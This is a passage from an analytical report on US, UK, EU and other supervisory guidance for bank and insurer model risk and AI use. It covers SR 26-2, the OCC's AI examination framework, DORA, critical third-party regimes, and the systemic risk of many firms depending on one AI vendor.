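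SR 11-7 also called for banks to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. Each entry was to record the model's purpose, actual use, any restrictions on use, inputs, validation dates and the people responsible for it. A regulator would need such a list to measure how much a bank relies on any one model.

SR 11-7 was guidance, so a bank did not break the law merely by departing from it, but examiners could still act on the underlying problem. In January 2013, for example, the OCC ordered JPMorgan to correct unsafe or unsound practices that included poor model risk management in its Chief Investment Office.

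### SR 26-2, its replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the OCC's handbook on the subject and its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it uses many complex models or does business that is unusual for a community bank.

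The new, narrower definition of a model covers only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, like that in some spreadsheets, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. JPMorgan's value-at-risk spreadsheets would still count because they applied statistical theory. A program that refuses every applicant who lacks proof of address probably would not count, however many applications it decides.

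Banks are to give more attention to models that matter more. SR 26-2 bases a model's materiality on its exposure and its purpose. "Model exposure" means how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, rather than an amount the bank could lose. One measure is the size of the portfolio the model affects. Assessing purpose takes judgment. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank higher.

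Suppose a bank has 40 billion of loans. A model that scores applicants for 24 billion of them has a large exposure, and one that sets prices for 200 million of boat loans has a small one. A third model affects only 2 billion of derivatives, but the bank uses it to calculate its required capital, and that purpose makes it more material than its exposure alone would. The first model covers 60% of the loans, which is close to a decision share, but the bank uses that figure only to decide how thoroughly to test the model. The model deserves more scrutiny than the boat-loan model, which covers 0.5%. If it passes, SR 26-2 does not discourage the bank from extending it to the other 40%.

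The new guidance keeps effective challenge, and the experts who provide it still need enough independence to be objective and enough standing to bring about changes. But the agencies no longer suggest a yearly review, and they now say the quality of validation depends on its rigor rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. A small team might validate well without a separate department, but JPMorgan's experience suggests that reviewers' place in the organisation affects how rigorous they can be.

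The same principles apply to a scoring model that a bank buys. The vendor may keep the code and data secret, but supervisors still advise the bank to learn how the model works, have someone validate it and check its results. Supervisors' powers over vendors come from other rules.

### When a model runs before anyone has validated it

SR 26-2 comes closest to a cap in a short passage on unvalidated models. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank may urgently need a model that hasn't been validated. If unemployment suddenly doubles, for example, its old scoring model may become useless months before it can finish testing a new one. The agencies advise the bank to tell those affected about the new model's limitations and to choose suitable controls, such as "placing limits on model use" or monitoring its performance more closely.

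A bank could apply this advice by using the new model only for loans below 5,000, and for no more than a tenth of new lending, until the validators finish. This would be a true ceiling on the model's share of decisions, but it would be temporary and the bank would choose the number.

SR 11-7 had given limits on model use a wider role, listing them among the tools for managing the risk that remains even after skilled modelling and robust validation. The corresponding passage in SR 26-2 advises users to understand a model's limitations, monitor it, review its relevance and supplement its output with other analysis, but leaves out limits on use. A bank can still set them. The case for a permanent cap rests on this remaining risk, because a validated model can still be wrong about thousands of people at once, so on this point SR 11-7 supported a cap more than SR 26-2 does.

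### Risk that no single review shows

Supervisors have long known that models can fail together. SR 26-2 advises banks to assess model risk "both individually and in aggregate", in a passage that takes much of its content from the earlier SR 11-7. Aggregate risk arises when models are linked, for example when one model's output feeds another or when several models rely on the same data, assumptions or methods.

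Suppose a bank has separate models for credit cards, car loans, personal loans, mortgages and small business loans, and none covers more than 30% of its lending. All five use the same forecast of unemployment. Each model's validator takes the forecast as given and finds that the model works well. If the forecast is far too low, the bank will approve too many borrowers for all five kinds of lending in the same year.

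A good inventory would reveal this, since a search for the forecast would return five entries covering all of the bank's lending. The rules on connected borrowers require a similar search, and also set numerical tests of dependence and a ceiling for the combined total. SR 26-2 has no numerical tests of dependence for connected models, no method of calculating aggregate model risk, and no level at which a bank should reduce it.

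### The footnote on generative and agentic AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a decision-tree credit score, even if the bank calls it AI, but not a language model that reads bank statements. The footnote also says that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

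Many lending systems combine language models with conventional ones. A language model might extract an applicant's income from payslips and pass the figure to a conventional scoring model. The scoring model is in scope, and testing it includes checking the quality of its inputs, so a careful validator would also check the extracted incomes. If the language model instead writes a recommendation for a loan officer, its output doesn't feed into an in-scope model whose testing would prompt that check.

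In April the agencies promised to request public comment "in the near future", a step that often comes before new guidance. They do not appear to have published the request by early December.

### The OCC's guide for examiners

On November 4, 2026, without waiting for the answers, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence. The term includes ordinary chatbots and scoring models, and does not imply abilities beyond a human's. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI, since SR 26-2 covers the rest.

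The framework has sixteen components, from data governance to internal audit. The first concerns a system's purpose. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what each system is and isn't designed to do, who may use it, which data it can reach, which actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. An inventory can then link these limits to the system's owner and its degree of autonomy. Much of this would be missing from a conventional model inventory, because a scoring model takes no actions.

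The OCC also gives examiners an illustrative way to sort AI uses into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency" (how far the system rather than a person decides or acts), instead of by how sophisticated the technology is. Other relevant factors include whether the bank can reverse an action and how broad the system's permissions are. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

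Under these criteria, a bank could place one language model in three tiers, depending on the task. Drafting an internal memo would presumably rank low, because someone can delete a bad draft. Recommending that an officer refuse a small loan would rank higher, because a customer could suffer, although the officer can reconsider. Sending customers' money to other banks without approval would rank highest, because the bank may never get it back.

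This is a better basis for controlling agents than SR 26-2's materiality. The invoice-matching agent described earlier can redirect large payments, but its exposure in SR 26-2's sense would be small. Even without the footnote, SR 26-2's definition of a model would also exclude the OCC's simple rule-based agent if its rules had no basis in statistical or financial theory. Under the OCC's framework, higher-consequence uses may warrant tighter restrictions on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. The framework does not specify a monetary limit like those banks give loan officers.

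The framework also clears up some of the confusion the ECB found among banks about a "human in the loop". As Morrison Foerster summarise the OCC's usage, a person in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a person "on the loop" actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. An employee who only explains an automated refusal afterwards would fit neither description.

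*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess their own AI with it. Banks may follow it anyway. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that they typically comply closely with such guidance. Examiners turned the 2006 numerical thresholds for property lending into something like caps. They could not do the same with the AI framework, because it gives no figure for a bank's reliance on one model.

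### Whether banks should add up their AI risk

The OCC told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and said that banks need not define a separate AI risk appetite. A risk appetite is the amount of risk a bank's board is willing to accept, and banks often express it as limits. An AI risk appetite could naturally include a cap on the share of lending decisions that depend on one AI model. Under the framework, a board may still set an AI risk appetite or include such a cap in its operational risk limits, but examiners have no reason to expect either.

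The OCC also said that the framework implies no requirement to aggregate AI risk. This is hard to reconcile with SR 26-2, under which a bank with five conventional models built on the same data should consider how they might fail together. There is no equivalent advice for a bank with five agents built on the same language model, even though the agents can act on their mistakes.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the OCC and SR 26-2 use "aggregate" in different senses. The OCC seems to be warning against a single total for everything that involves AI, which would mean little because it would combine memo drafting with payments. AI's contribution to credit losses belongs with credit risk, where the bank already measures it. SR 26-2, by contrast, addresses common causes. A bank can trace which systems depend on one model without producing any total.

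But assigning each AI use to an existing category can hide a common cause. Suppose a bank rents one language model to summarise loan applicants' accounts, sort fraud alerts and draft replies to complaints. After an update, the model sometimes misses the word "not". Some applicants who have not repaid a debt look as if they have, a few fraud alerts close too early, and some customers get the wrong answer. Credit, fraud and compliance staff each see a small problem within their own limits, and someone has to compare the three problems to find their shared cause.

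The framework lists "interdependencies" among the factors for classifying an AI use, and concentrations among the subjects that a bank's internal reports may include. An examiner could therefore ask which of the bank's systems rely on the same language model, but the OCC does not require the bank to know.

### Other supervisors

Supervisors elsewhere have taken broader or firmer approaches, though most of them also rely on guidance.

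| | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK: SS1/23 (2023) | Banks allowed to calculate capital requirements with their own models | Supervisory expectations, in effect since May 2024 |
| Canada: Guideline E-23 (2025) | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Supervisory expectations, taking effect in May 2027 |
| US state bank supervisors' AI framework (2026) | State-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms | Resource for examiners |
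| US insurance commissioners' AI bulletin (2023) | Insurers in states that adopt it | Guidance on existing insurance law |
| Colorado: Regulation 10-1-1 (2023, widened in 2025) | Life, private car and health insurers | Binding regulation |
| EU insurance authority's opinion on AI (2025) | Insurers, through national supervisors | Guidance on existing EU law |

The UK's SS1/23 is the most useful precedent for a cap. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority counts a method as a model even if its output is qualitative, so a language model that writes credit assessments could qualify. It also expects a bank's board to set a model risk appetite that includes limits on model use. The bank chooses those limits, but a supervisor can ask to see them. Canada's guideline expressly covers AI and machine learning and lists autonomy among the factors a firm should consider when rating a model's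 risk. Neither country has an exclusion like the footnote in SR 26-2.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), although most of the largest banks have federal charters. In September, the CSBS (2026), the states' umbrella group, released an AI framework that gives examiners suggested questions, documents and risk tiers. The framework covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By November, states were making AI part of routine supervision, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). Michigan had acted earlier, issuing a bulletin in January that Grant Thornton's *Why financial service providers need an AI systems program* describes as setting detailed expectations for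 governance and risk management.

Insurance supervisors worry more about unfair treatment of customers than about insurers' solvency. In its bulletin, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners asks each insurer for a written programme governing its use of AI, with controls that should reflect how much a decision could harm consumers and how much people are involved in making it. State of AI's *Regulated industry AI compliance overlay* reports that more than 24 states had adopted the bulletin by March 2025. The commissioners began a trial of their AI examination tool in twelve states in January 2026 and planned to run it until September, according to Containment AI's *NAIC's 2026 AI Evaluation Pilot Is Running* (2026).

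Colorado went further and wrote binding rules. A 2021 law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, such as shopping habits, or algorithms and models that rely on it, in ways that discriminate unfairly. The regulation that implements it requires an insurer to oversee these models at board level, keep an inventory of them and report to the state. The European opinion covers uses of AI in insurance that the EU's AI Act does not classify as high-risk. It therefore leaves out risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, which the act does classify as high-risk. The opinion asks supervisors to expect controls that match the risk of each use, including human oversight and record keeping.

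These insurance rules could miss outcome homogenization. An insurer might find no gap in refusal rates between racial groups even though every insurer refuses the same few people of each race, a pattern similar to the one Bommasani and colleagues found in census data. An insurer could not detect this overlap from its own decisions alone, because it does not see whom its competitors refuse.

### Flexible guidance and its critics

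The federal agencies have a reasonable argument for avoiding precise rules. The same language model can edit memos or release payments, so a rule written for the model would suit at most one of those uses. Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026) that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted lighter oversight for low-risk uses of AI. The technology also changes faster than agencies write rules. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says regulators have signalled that the pace of change makes definitive guidance impractical, but that banks must still deal with the risks.

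Existing powers may also be enough for many problems. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. A bank must obey lending and consumer protection law whether a person, a decision tree or a chatbot makes the decision. Setting a numerical limit too early could also do harm. If regulators had capped language models' share of decisions in 2023, they would have had to guess how accurate the models would become and how banks would use them.

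Critics reply that flexibility leaves the riskiest systems with the least guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, distinguishes telling staff not to use unapproved tools from having auditable evidence that they comply. It asks whether banks have an inventory of every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and employees' personal accounts. If a loan officer pastes an applicant's accounts into a personal chatbot, the bank's decisions then involve a model that is not in its inventory. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, describes how state attorneys general asked Congress in September to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

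The critics' case is stronger because supervisors have made formal criticism harder. SR 26-2 says that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The change is smaller than it sounds, because a 2021 rule already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. A footnote also still lets supervisors act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The OCC used this kind of power against JPMorgan in 2013.

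However, the OCC and the FDIC have since issued a rule that defines unsafe or unsound practices and sets out when examiners may formally demand a correction. *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, an OCC release reposted by Compliance Alliance, presents the rule as a way to focus on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators in October to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, saying they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. A bank's heavy reliance on one model may cause no loss for years, which makes it hard to show that the risk is significant before a loss occurs.

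A bank knows its own uses best, so the argument for flexibility works well for the controls on a particular system, but less well for concentration. A regulator can ask what share of a bank's lending depends on one language model without predicting how the technology will develop. The answer might be the same for a good model and a bad one, so the question would still be relevant as accuracy improves. The agencies could request this information now without setting a limit on that share.

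### How near the guidance comes to a cap

A bank could build a cap from parts of the existing guidance. It would identify the models from its inventory and use SR 26-2's measure of model exposure to find the value of the loans each one affects. Following the advice on aggregate risk, it would group models that share data or assumptions. It could use the OCC's criteria to set a lower cap for uses that are hard to reverse. People able to mount an effective challenge, rather than the business unit that wanted to use the model more, could decide whether to grant exceptions.

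A bank that breaches the Basel exposure limit must tell its supervisor immediately, but it has no comparable duty to tell anyone when the share of its small loans that one model in practice decides rises from 60% to 90%. An examiner could still ask who validated the model, how it performed in the last recession and what the bank would do if it failed. If the answers were alarming enough, the examiner could press for an order against an unsafe practice.

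## How do regulators handle many firms' dependence on one vendor?

A bank can't see how many of its competitors use the same language model, and neither can an examiner who visits only that bank. Regulators have dealt with this mainly by supervising the vendors. American bank regulators have had some power to do so since 1962, and the EU and the UK gained theirs in the past few years. These powers mostly concern whether a vendor's service keeps running, and none of them caps how much of the financial system may depend on one vendor.

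### How sensible choices create a weak point

Suppose twenty banks need a language model to read loan applicants' documents, and two vendors sell one. Each year there is a 1% chance that vendor A's service will break down badly enough to halt lending at the banks that use it, and a 2% chance that vendor B's will. The prices are the same, so every bank chooses A. The chance that all twenty banks stop lending in a given year is then 1 in 100. If ten had chosen B, and the two services broke down independently, the chance would be 1 in 5,000.

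Each bank's choice is reasonable on its own, so a supervisor who reviewed the banks one at a time would approve all twenty contracts. Splitting the banks between the two vendors would raise the expected number of bank shutdowns from 0.2 a year to 0.3. But if all twenty banks stop lending at once, their customers can't go to another bank, as they could if only one stopped. Each bank considers the harm to its own business and ignores this extra harm to others, which economists call an externality.

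Banks that want generative AI also have few vendors to choose from. Developing a generative AI model in-house takes so much money and talent that a firm must often either use one of the leading models or do without, according to *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The report is by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. According to minutes quoted in Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*, a Bank of England group on AI similarly found that concentration "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision", particularly in models and computing, where alternatives can be scarce.

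A firm that builds its own model may still depend on an outside vendor. Most of the banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops had developed their own credit and fraud models, but the models tended to run on cloud providers' computers. The FSB divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and applications. A bank that buys a chatbot, a document reader and a fraud tool from three companies may have spread its risk less than it believes, because all three tools could rely on the same model in the same data centre. Some technology groups also sell both the model and the computing it runs on.

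A failure at one vendor can quickly disrupt many firms. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services' data centres in Virginia disrupted companies around the world, including Lloyds Bank in Britain. A language model can also disrupt its users without failing. When a vendor retires an old version, all the banks using it must move to a new one at about the same time, and the new version may give different results for the same bank statement. Insurers faced a similar change in 2011, when the vendor of a hurricane model that many of them used revised it.

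### What the figures measure

The most useful national figures come from a survey of about 120 British financial firms, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in November 2024. A third of the firms' AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. The top three cloud providers received 73% of the firms' mentions of cloud providers, and the top three model providers received 44% of the mentions of model providers, up from 18% in 2022. These shares don't measure how much work each supplier's model did, and they predate most banks' use of agents.

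*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, gives market shares for software that financial firms use. The top four vendors of risk management systems hold more than half of that market, and the top three vendors of financial reporting and analytics software hold more than 60% of theirs. By one estimate, ChatGPT has over 60% of generative AI subscriptions. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from commercial websites and the ChatGPT estimate is not specific to finance.

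The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warned of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". An accompanying ECB article found that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside provider, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). That figure doesn't measure concentration, because the incidents could have come from one provider or many. The ECB also found that a few large providers outside the EU do much of the banks' outsourced technology work, and that no cyber incident has yet endangered the euro area banking system as a whole.

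Particle.news' *AI Push in Finance Draws Fresh Warning From Spain’s Central Bank* reports European Banking Authority data showing that roughly 70% of banks' technology providers are outside the EU and about half are in the United States. Providers' location affects whether European regulators can enforce their rules, but these figures cover providers of every kind and are little help in judging how much banks depend on any one of them.

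None of these figures is a decision share, and most regulators have not collected the data to calculate one. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many of these authorities had asked firms whether they used outside AI models, but only a few had asked how important those models were to the business. EU regulators may soon know more than most, because financial firms there must now keep a register of their technology contracts that identifies which ones support critical functions.

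### American guidance and a law from 1962

The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued joint guidance on suppliers in June 2023. It covers the life of a contract, from planning and due diligence to monitoring and termination, and advises more care when the supplier supports a critical activity. It also advises banks to consider how they would move the work to another company or bring it in-house, and whether relying on a single provider, such as a subcontractor, for several activities adds risk.

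A bank could follow all of this advice and still choose the same vendor as every other bank, because the guidance concerns the bank's own risk. An examiner who finds a badly managed contract can press the bank to fix it, but neither of them has to check how many other banks have signed with the same company.

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets a bank's regulator examine bookkeeping, statistical or similar work that the bank hands to an outside company, as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify the regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first. Regulators jointly examine some of the largest technology suppliers and share reports with the banks that use them. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon office in Virginia in April 2019 to review its cloud business.

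Scoring loan applicants with a rented model seems to be the kind of statistical work the act covers. It is less clear whether the act would let examiners inspect how a developer trained a general-purpose model that a bank uses to summarise documents. Either way, the act lets regulators look for faults in a vendor's service but does not limit how many banks the vendor may serve.

The United States has no list of critical technology vendors like those in Europe. In August 2019, after a hacker stole Capital One customers' data from Amazon's servers, two members of Congress asked a council of federal financial regulators to consider designating the three biggest cloud providers as systemically important. The council did not do so. The credit union regulator also lacks the authority to examine suppliers, which Congress let expire at the end of 2001. In a May 2025 report on AI, the Government Accountability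 Office was still urging Congress to restore it.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It comes closer than the American rules to treating a supplier like a large borrower. Before a firm signs a technology contract for a critical or important function, it must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier. It must also check whether the new contract would leave it with several such contracts with that supplier or with suppliers "closely connected" to it. If so, it must weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different suppliers.

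DORA follows the same reasoning as the Basel rules on connected counterparties, but it has no numerical tests of connection and no limit on a firm's total reliance on connected vendors. Suppose a bank keeps its accounts on Microsoft's cloud and wants to rent an OpenAI model. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells its models, so the bank should probably consider whether the two companies are closely connected. If it concludes that they are, it can record its reasons for preferring the model and still sign the contract.

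Firms must also have a tested plan for leaving any supplier of a critical function without disrupting their business or harming customers. Machado, of the ECB's Supervisory Board, advised banks to rely less on cloud providers' proprietary technology so that they could move more easily. A bank that replaces a language model has to move its data and also retest every system that uses the model's output, because the new model may interpret the same payslip differently. The bank should preferably do this testing before an emergency forces the change.

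DORA also lets the EU directly supervise vendors that its banking, insurance and securities authorities jointly designate as critical. The authorities consider what would happen if a vendor failed, how important its financial customers are, whether those customers rely on it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. Heavy use of a vendor therefore leads to closer oversight, much as exceeding the 2006 thresholds for American property lending led to closer examination.

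The authorities published their first list on November 18, 2025. It included nineteen companies, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg, Accenture and Deutsche Telekom. None of the nineteen mainly develops AI models. The authorities are supposed to update the list every year, so an AI developer could be added later.

The authority leading oversight of a critical provider can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. To address concentration, it could recommend technical arrangements that stop one fault from reaching every customer, perhaps by releasing updates to a few banks at a time. The provider may reject a recommendation, but it must explain why, and the authority may make the refusal public. A provider that withholds information faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover,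 for up to six months.

If a critical provider leaves a serious weakness uncorrected, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. This is the act's strongest measure against dependence on a vendor. The act doesn't set a market share above which supervisors must intervene, so a vendor that ran its service well could supply every bank in the EU.

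### The UK's critical third parties

British regulators took nine years to move from monitoring dependence on shared vendors to supervising one. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring it in 2017 and focused on cloud providers from 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). In 2021 the committee concluded that growing reliance on a few providers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023, and the regime took effect in January 2025. When Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked why the company had still not been designated. The Treasury designated no vendors until eighteen months after the regime took effect, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK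 CTP regime*.

The UK's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on July 13, 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names them as companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes a failure or disruption in the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Linklaters expects more designations over time (*UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, 2026).

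A critical third party must know what its important services depend on, test whether they could survive a severe disruption, report serious incidents and plan for how a service would end. The regulators can investigate it and direct it to act. If it breaks the rules, they can limit the services it provides to financial firms or bar it from providing them. Like the EU's power to order firms to leave a provider, this power addresses a vendor's poor management, not the number of firms that depend on it.

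Supervision could increase concentration if banks took it as a sign that a vendor was safe, as investors did with officially recognised credit ratings before 2008. The British rules guard against this by forbidding a vendor to present its designation as a regulator's endorsement. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) stresses that, even when they use a designated vendor, firms must still understand their dependencies, test their response to a disruption and keep workable exit plans.

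No stand-alone AI developer is on the British list either, though three of the four groups develop their own models and sell other developers' models through their clouds. A bank that rents a model through one of these clouds has a contract with a supervised company, while a bank that rents the same model directly from its developer may not. It is unclear in either case how closely regulators examine the model itself. They concentrate on services whose interruption would endanger the financial system, and most banks can keep lending for a few days without a language model.

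### Insurance commissioners and model vendors

The European regimes cover insurers as well as banks. In the United States, state insurance commissioners regulate insurers and have mostly indirect control over vendors. In their 2023 bulletin on AI, the commissioners ask insurers to investigate a vendor before using its data or models, and to seek contract terms that let the insurer audit the vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. A small insurer may struggle to get these terms from a large AI company.

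The commissioners set up a group to work on outside data and models. A draft the group discussed in late 2025 would have vendors register with state regulators if insurers used their products for certain decisions about customers, such as setting prices. Regulators could then question a vendor once instead of sending the same questions through each insurer that uses it. Registration would also give regulators a list of vendors in use, which they could combine with insurers' filings to estimate how much business depends on each one. The draft did not propose a limit on how much business could depend on one vendor.

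| | What it requires | Strongest step against a vendor or its use |
|---|---|---|
| US interagency guidance (2023) | Banks manage each supplier from selection to exit | Regulators order a bank to correct an unsafe arrangement |
| US Bank Service Company Act (1962) | Banks report contracts, and regulators may examine the work | Regulators treat the vendor's work as the bank's own |
| EU: DORA (applied from 2025) | Firms assess concentration and test exit plans, and critical providers accept oversight | Supervisors order firms to stop using a service |
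| UK critical third parties regime (2025) | Critical providers test their services and report incidents | Regulators restrict or bar services to financial firms |
| US insurance bulletin (2023) and vendor proposal (2025) | Insurers check vendors, and some vendors would register | Regulators act against the insurer |

The insurance commissioners' work concerns whether a vendor's model treats customers correctly, while the banking regimes mainly cover outages and cyberattacks. If a model shared by forty banks runs all year without an outage but wrongly rejects recent immigrants, its vendor may have no incident to report, and the banks' own validation may also miss the error.

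### The European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Macroprudential policies try to reduce such threats, for example by making all banks hold more capital during a credit boom. In their December 2025 report for the board's scientific committee, Cecchetti and colleagues asked how AI might cause or worsen a financial crisis.

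The report begins with five sources of systemic risk. Banks fund long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at once. Many firms may be exposed to the same shock, and one firm's losses can spread to others through the contracts between them. Some services have so few suppliers that nobody can replace one that fails. Borrowing magnifies booms and busts. The report then lists eleven features of today's AI and assesses which of the five sources each one could worsen.

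The concentration of providers and the uniformity of models each worsen four of the five. When there are only a few AI providers, many firms depend on each one, and a firm whose provider fails has few alternatives and faces a high cost of switching. Firms that use similar models tend to make similar investments and react the same way to bad news, which deepens a downturn. If they then discover that the models are faulty, they may all rush to undo the decisions based on them.

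This is a careful argument about how a crisis could happen, but "four of the five" does not measure the danger. Cecchetti and colleagues recorded only whether a connection existed, not how strong it was, and they point out that a feature linked to two sources could be more dangerous than one linked to four. They linked only one feature, the difficulty of monitoring AI, to all five. Their examples of concentration are mostly older ones, such as card networks and the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

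They then conclude, with qualifications, that regulators' existing tools are enough. The tools they list include extra capital, cash reserves, limits on borrowing, and "large exposure and concentration limits". They expect regulators will have to recalibrate some of these, for example by requiring banks to hold more cash in case AI speeds up withdrawals. Supervisors could also demand more capital from an individual bank that used AI imprudently. The extra capital could in principle rise with the bank's reliance on one model, much as European insurers must hold more capital when they invest heavily in one company.

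Existing exposure limits do not restrict dependence on AI vendors, because they cover what a vendor owes the bank and not the loans that depend on the vendor's judgment. Suppose a bank with 1 billion of capital pays a vendor 5 million a year in advance. If the vendor goes bankrupt, the bank can lose at most that 5 million, which is 0.5% of its capital, and the exposure limit is 25%. The vendor's model may have approved 400 million of the bank's loans, but the limit does not count them.

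Cecchetti and colleagues seem to recognise this. Later in the report they write that provider concentration and model uniformity may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". This is hard to reconcile with their qualified yes, unless they meant only that existing tools can make banks strong enough to withstand a shock from AI, not that the tools can prevent the concentration that causes it. If so, the report cautiously favours new measures against concentration, though it does not propose a cap on a model's share of decisions.

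Any such measure would have to work through the banks. The report explains that the EU's macroprudential authorities cannot regulate AI providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. DORA fills part of this gap, but it covers only the resilience of designated providers' services.

### The FSB's work in 2026

In June the FSB (2026) proposed twelve "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI, two of which concern cyber, technology and third-party risks. The FSB strongly encouraged boards to consult them, but it said they were not an international standard and should not influence a firm's choice of technology. A regulator would therefore have little basis for using them to tell a bank that too much of its work depended on one model.

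The FSB warned that people may find it difficult or impossible to reverse an AI agent's actions, and suggested treating agents as "synthetic employees" and adapting staff controls to them, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). This idea fits awkwardly when agents come from a shared vendor, because an agent rented by twenty banks would be like one employee working at all of them.

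The FSB also said it had not written the practices to address the risks that had recently emerged from frontier AI models, though some of the practices would help. It planned to publish a final version in October. In August its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, separately warned governments about the dangers of frontier AI in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026).

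### Would it help to spread firms across more vendors?

If regulators limited a vendor's share, some firms would have to use a vendor they had judged worse or more expensive. A bank that splits its work between two language models must also test both, train staff on both and secure two sets of connections. Much of that cost is the same for a small bank as for a large one. The FSB, though concerned about concentration, also warned that a firm with too many providers can end up with systems too complex to manage well.

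Large vendors may also be safer. According to EconoTimes, the ECB's cyber article says they can have early access to advanced AI models and the expertise to defend their customers with them. This advantage has probably grown as AI has become better at finding weaknesses in software. Moving a bank from a well-defended vendor to a poorly defended one could make a break-in more likely, even while reducing the number of banks a single break-in could reach.

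If all twenty banks in the example use vendor A, there is a 1% chance each year that they all stop lending. If ten use A and ten use the less reliable B, that chance falls to 0.02%, but there is a 2.96% chance that ten of them stop. Splitting the banks reduces the expected harm only if a shutdown of all twenty is more than about three times as bad as a shutdown of ten. If B were as reliable as A, a full shutdown would only need to be more than twice as bad.

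A total shutdown of card payments could easily be that much worse than a shutdown at half the banks, because people could no longer use another bank's card and would have no way to buy food. Most mortgage applications take weeks anyway, so a day's delay at every bank may be little more than twice as bad as a day's delay at half of them. A rule that required several vendors for every use of AI would therefore be hard to justify. The objection is much weaker against a rule that covers only a few services people cannot do without.

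These figures also assume that the two vendors fail independently. The benefit of using two shrinks if both run on the same cloud. For errors of judgment it may be small, since language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Banks could instead download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its internal settings, and run it on their own computers. This would protect them from the developer's outages, but if many banks chose the same model, they would still share its errors. Cecchetti and colleagues add that decentralised models like these could escape oversight.

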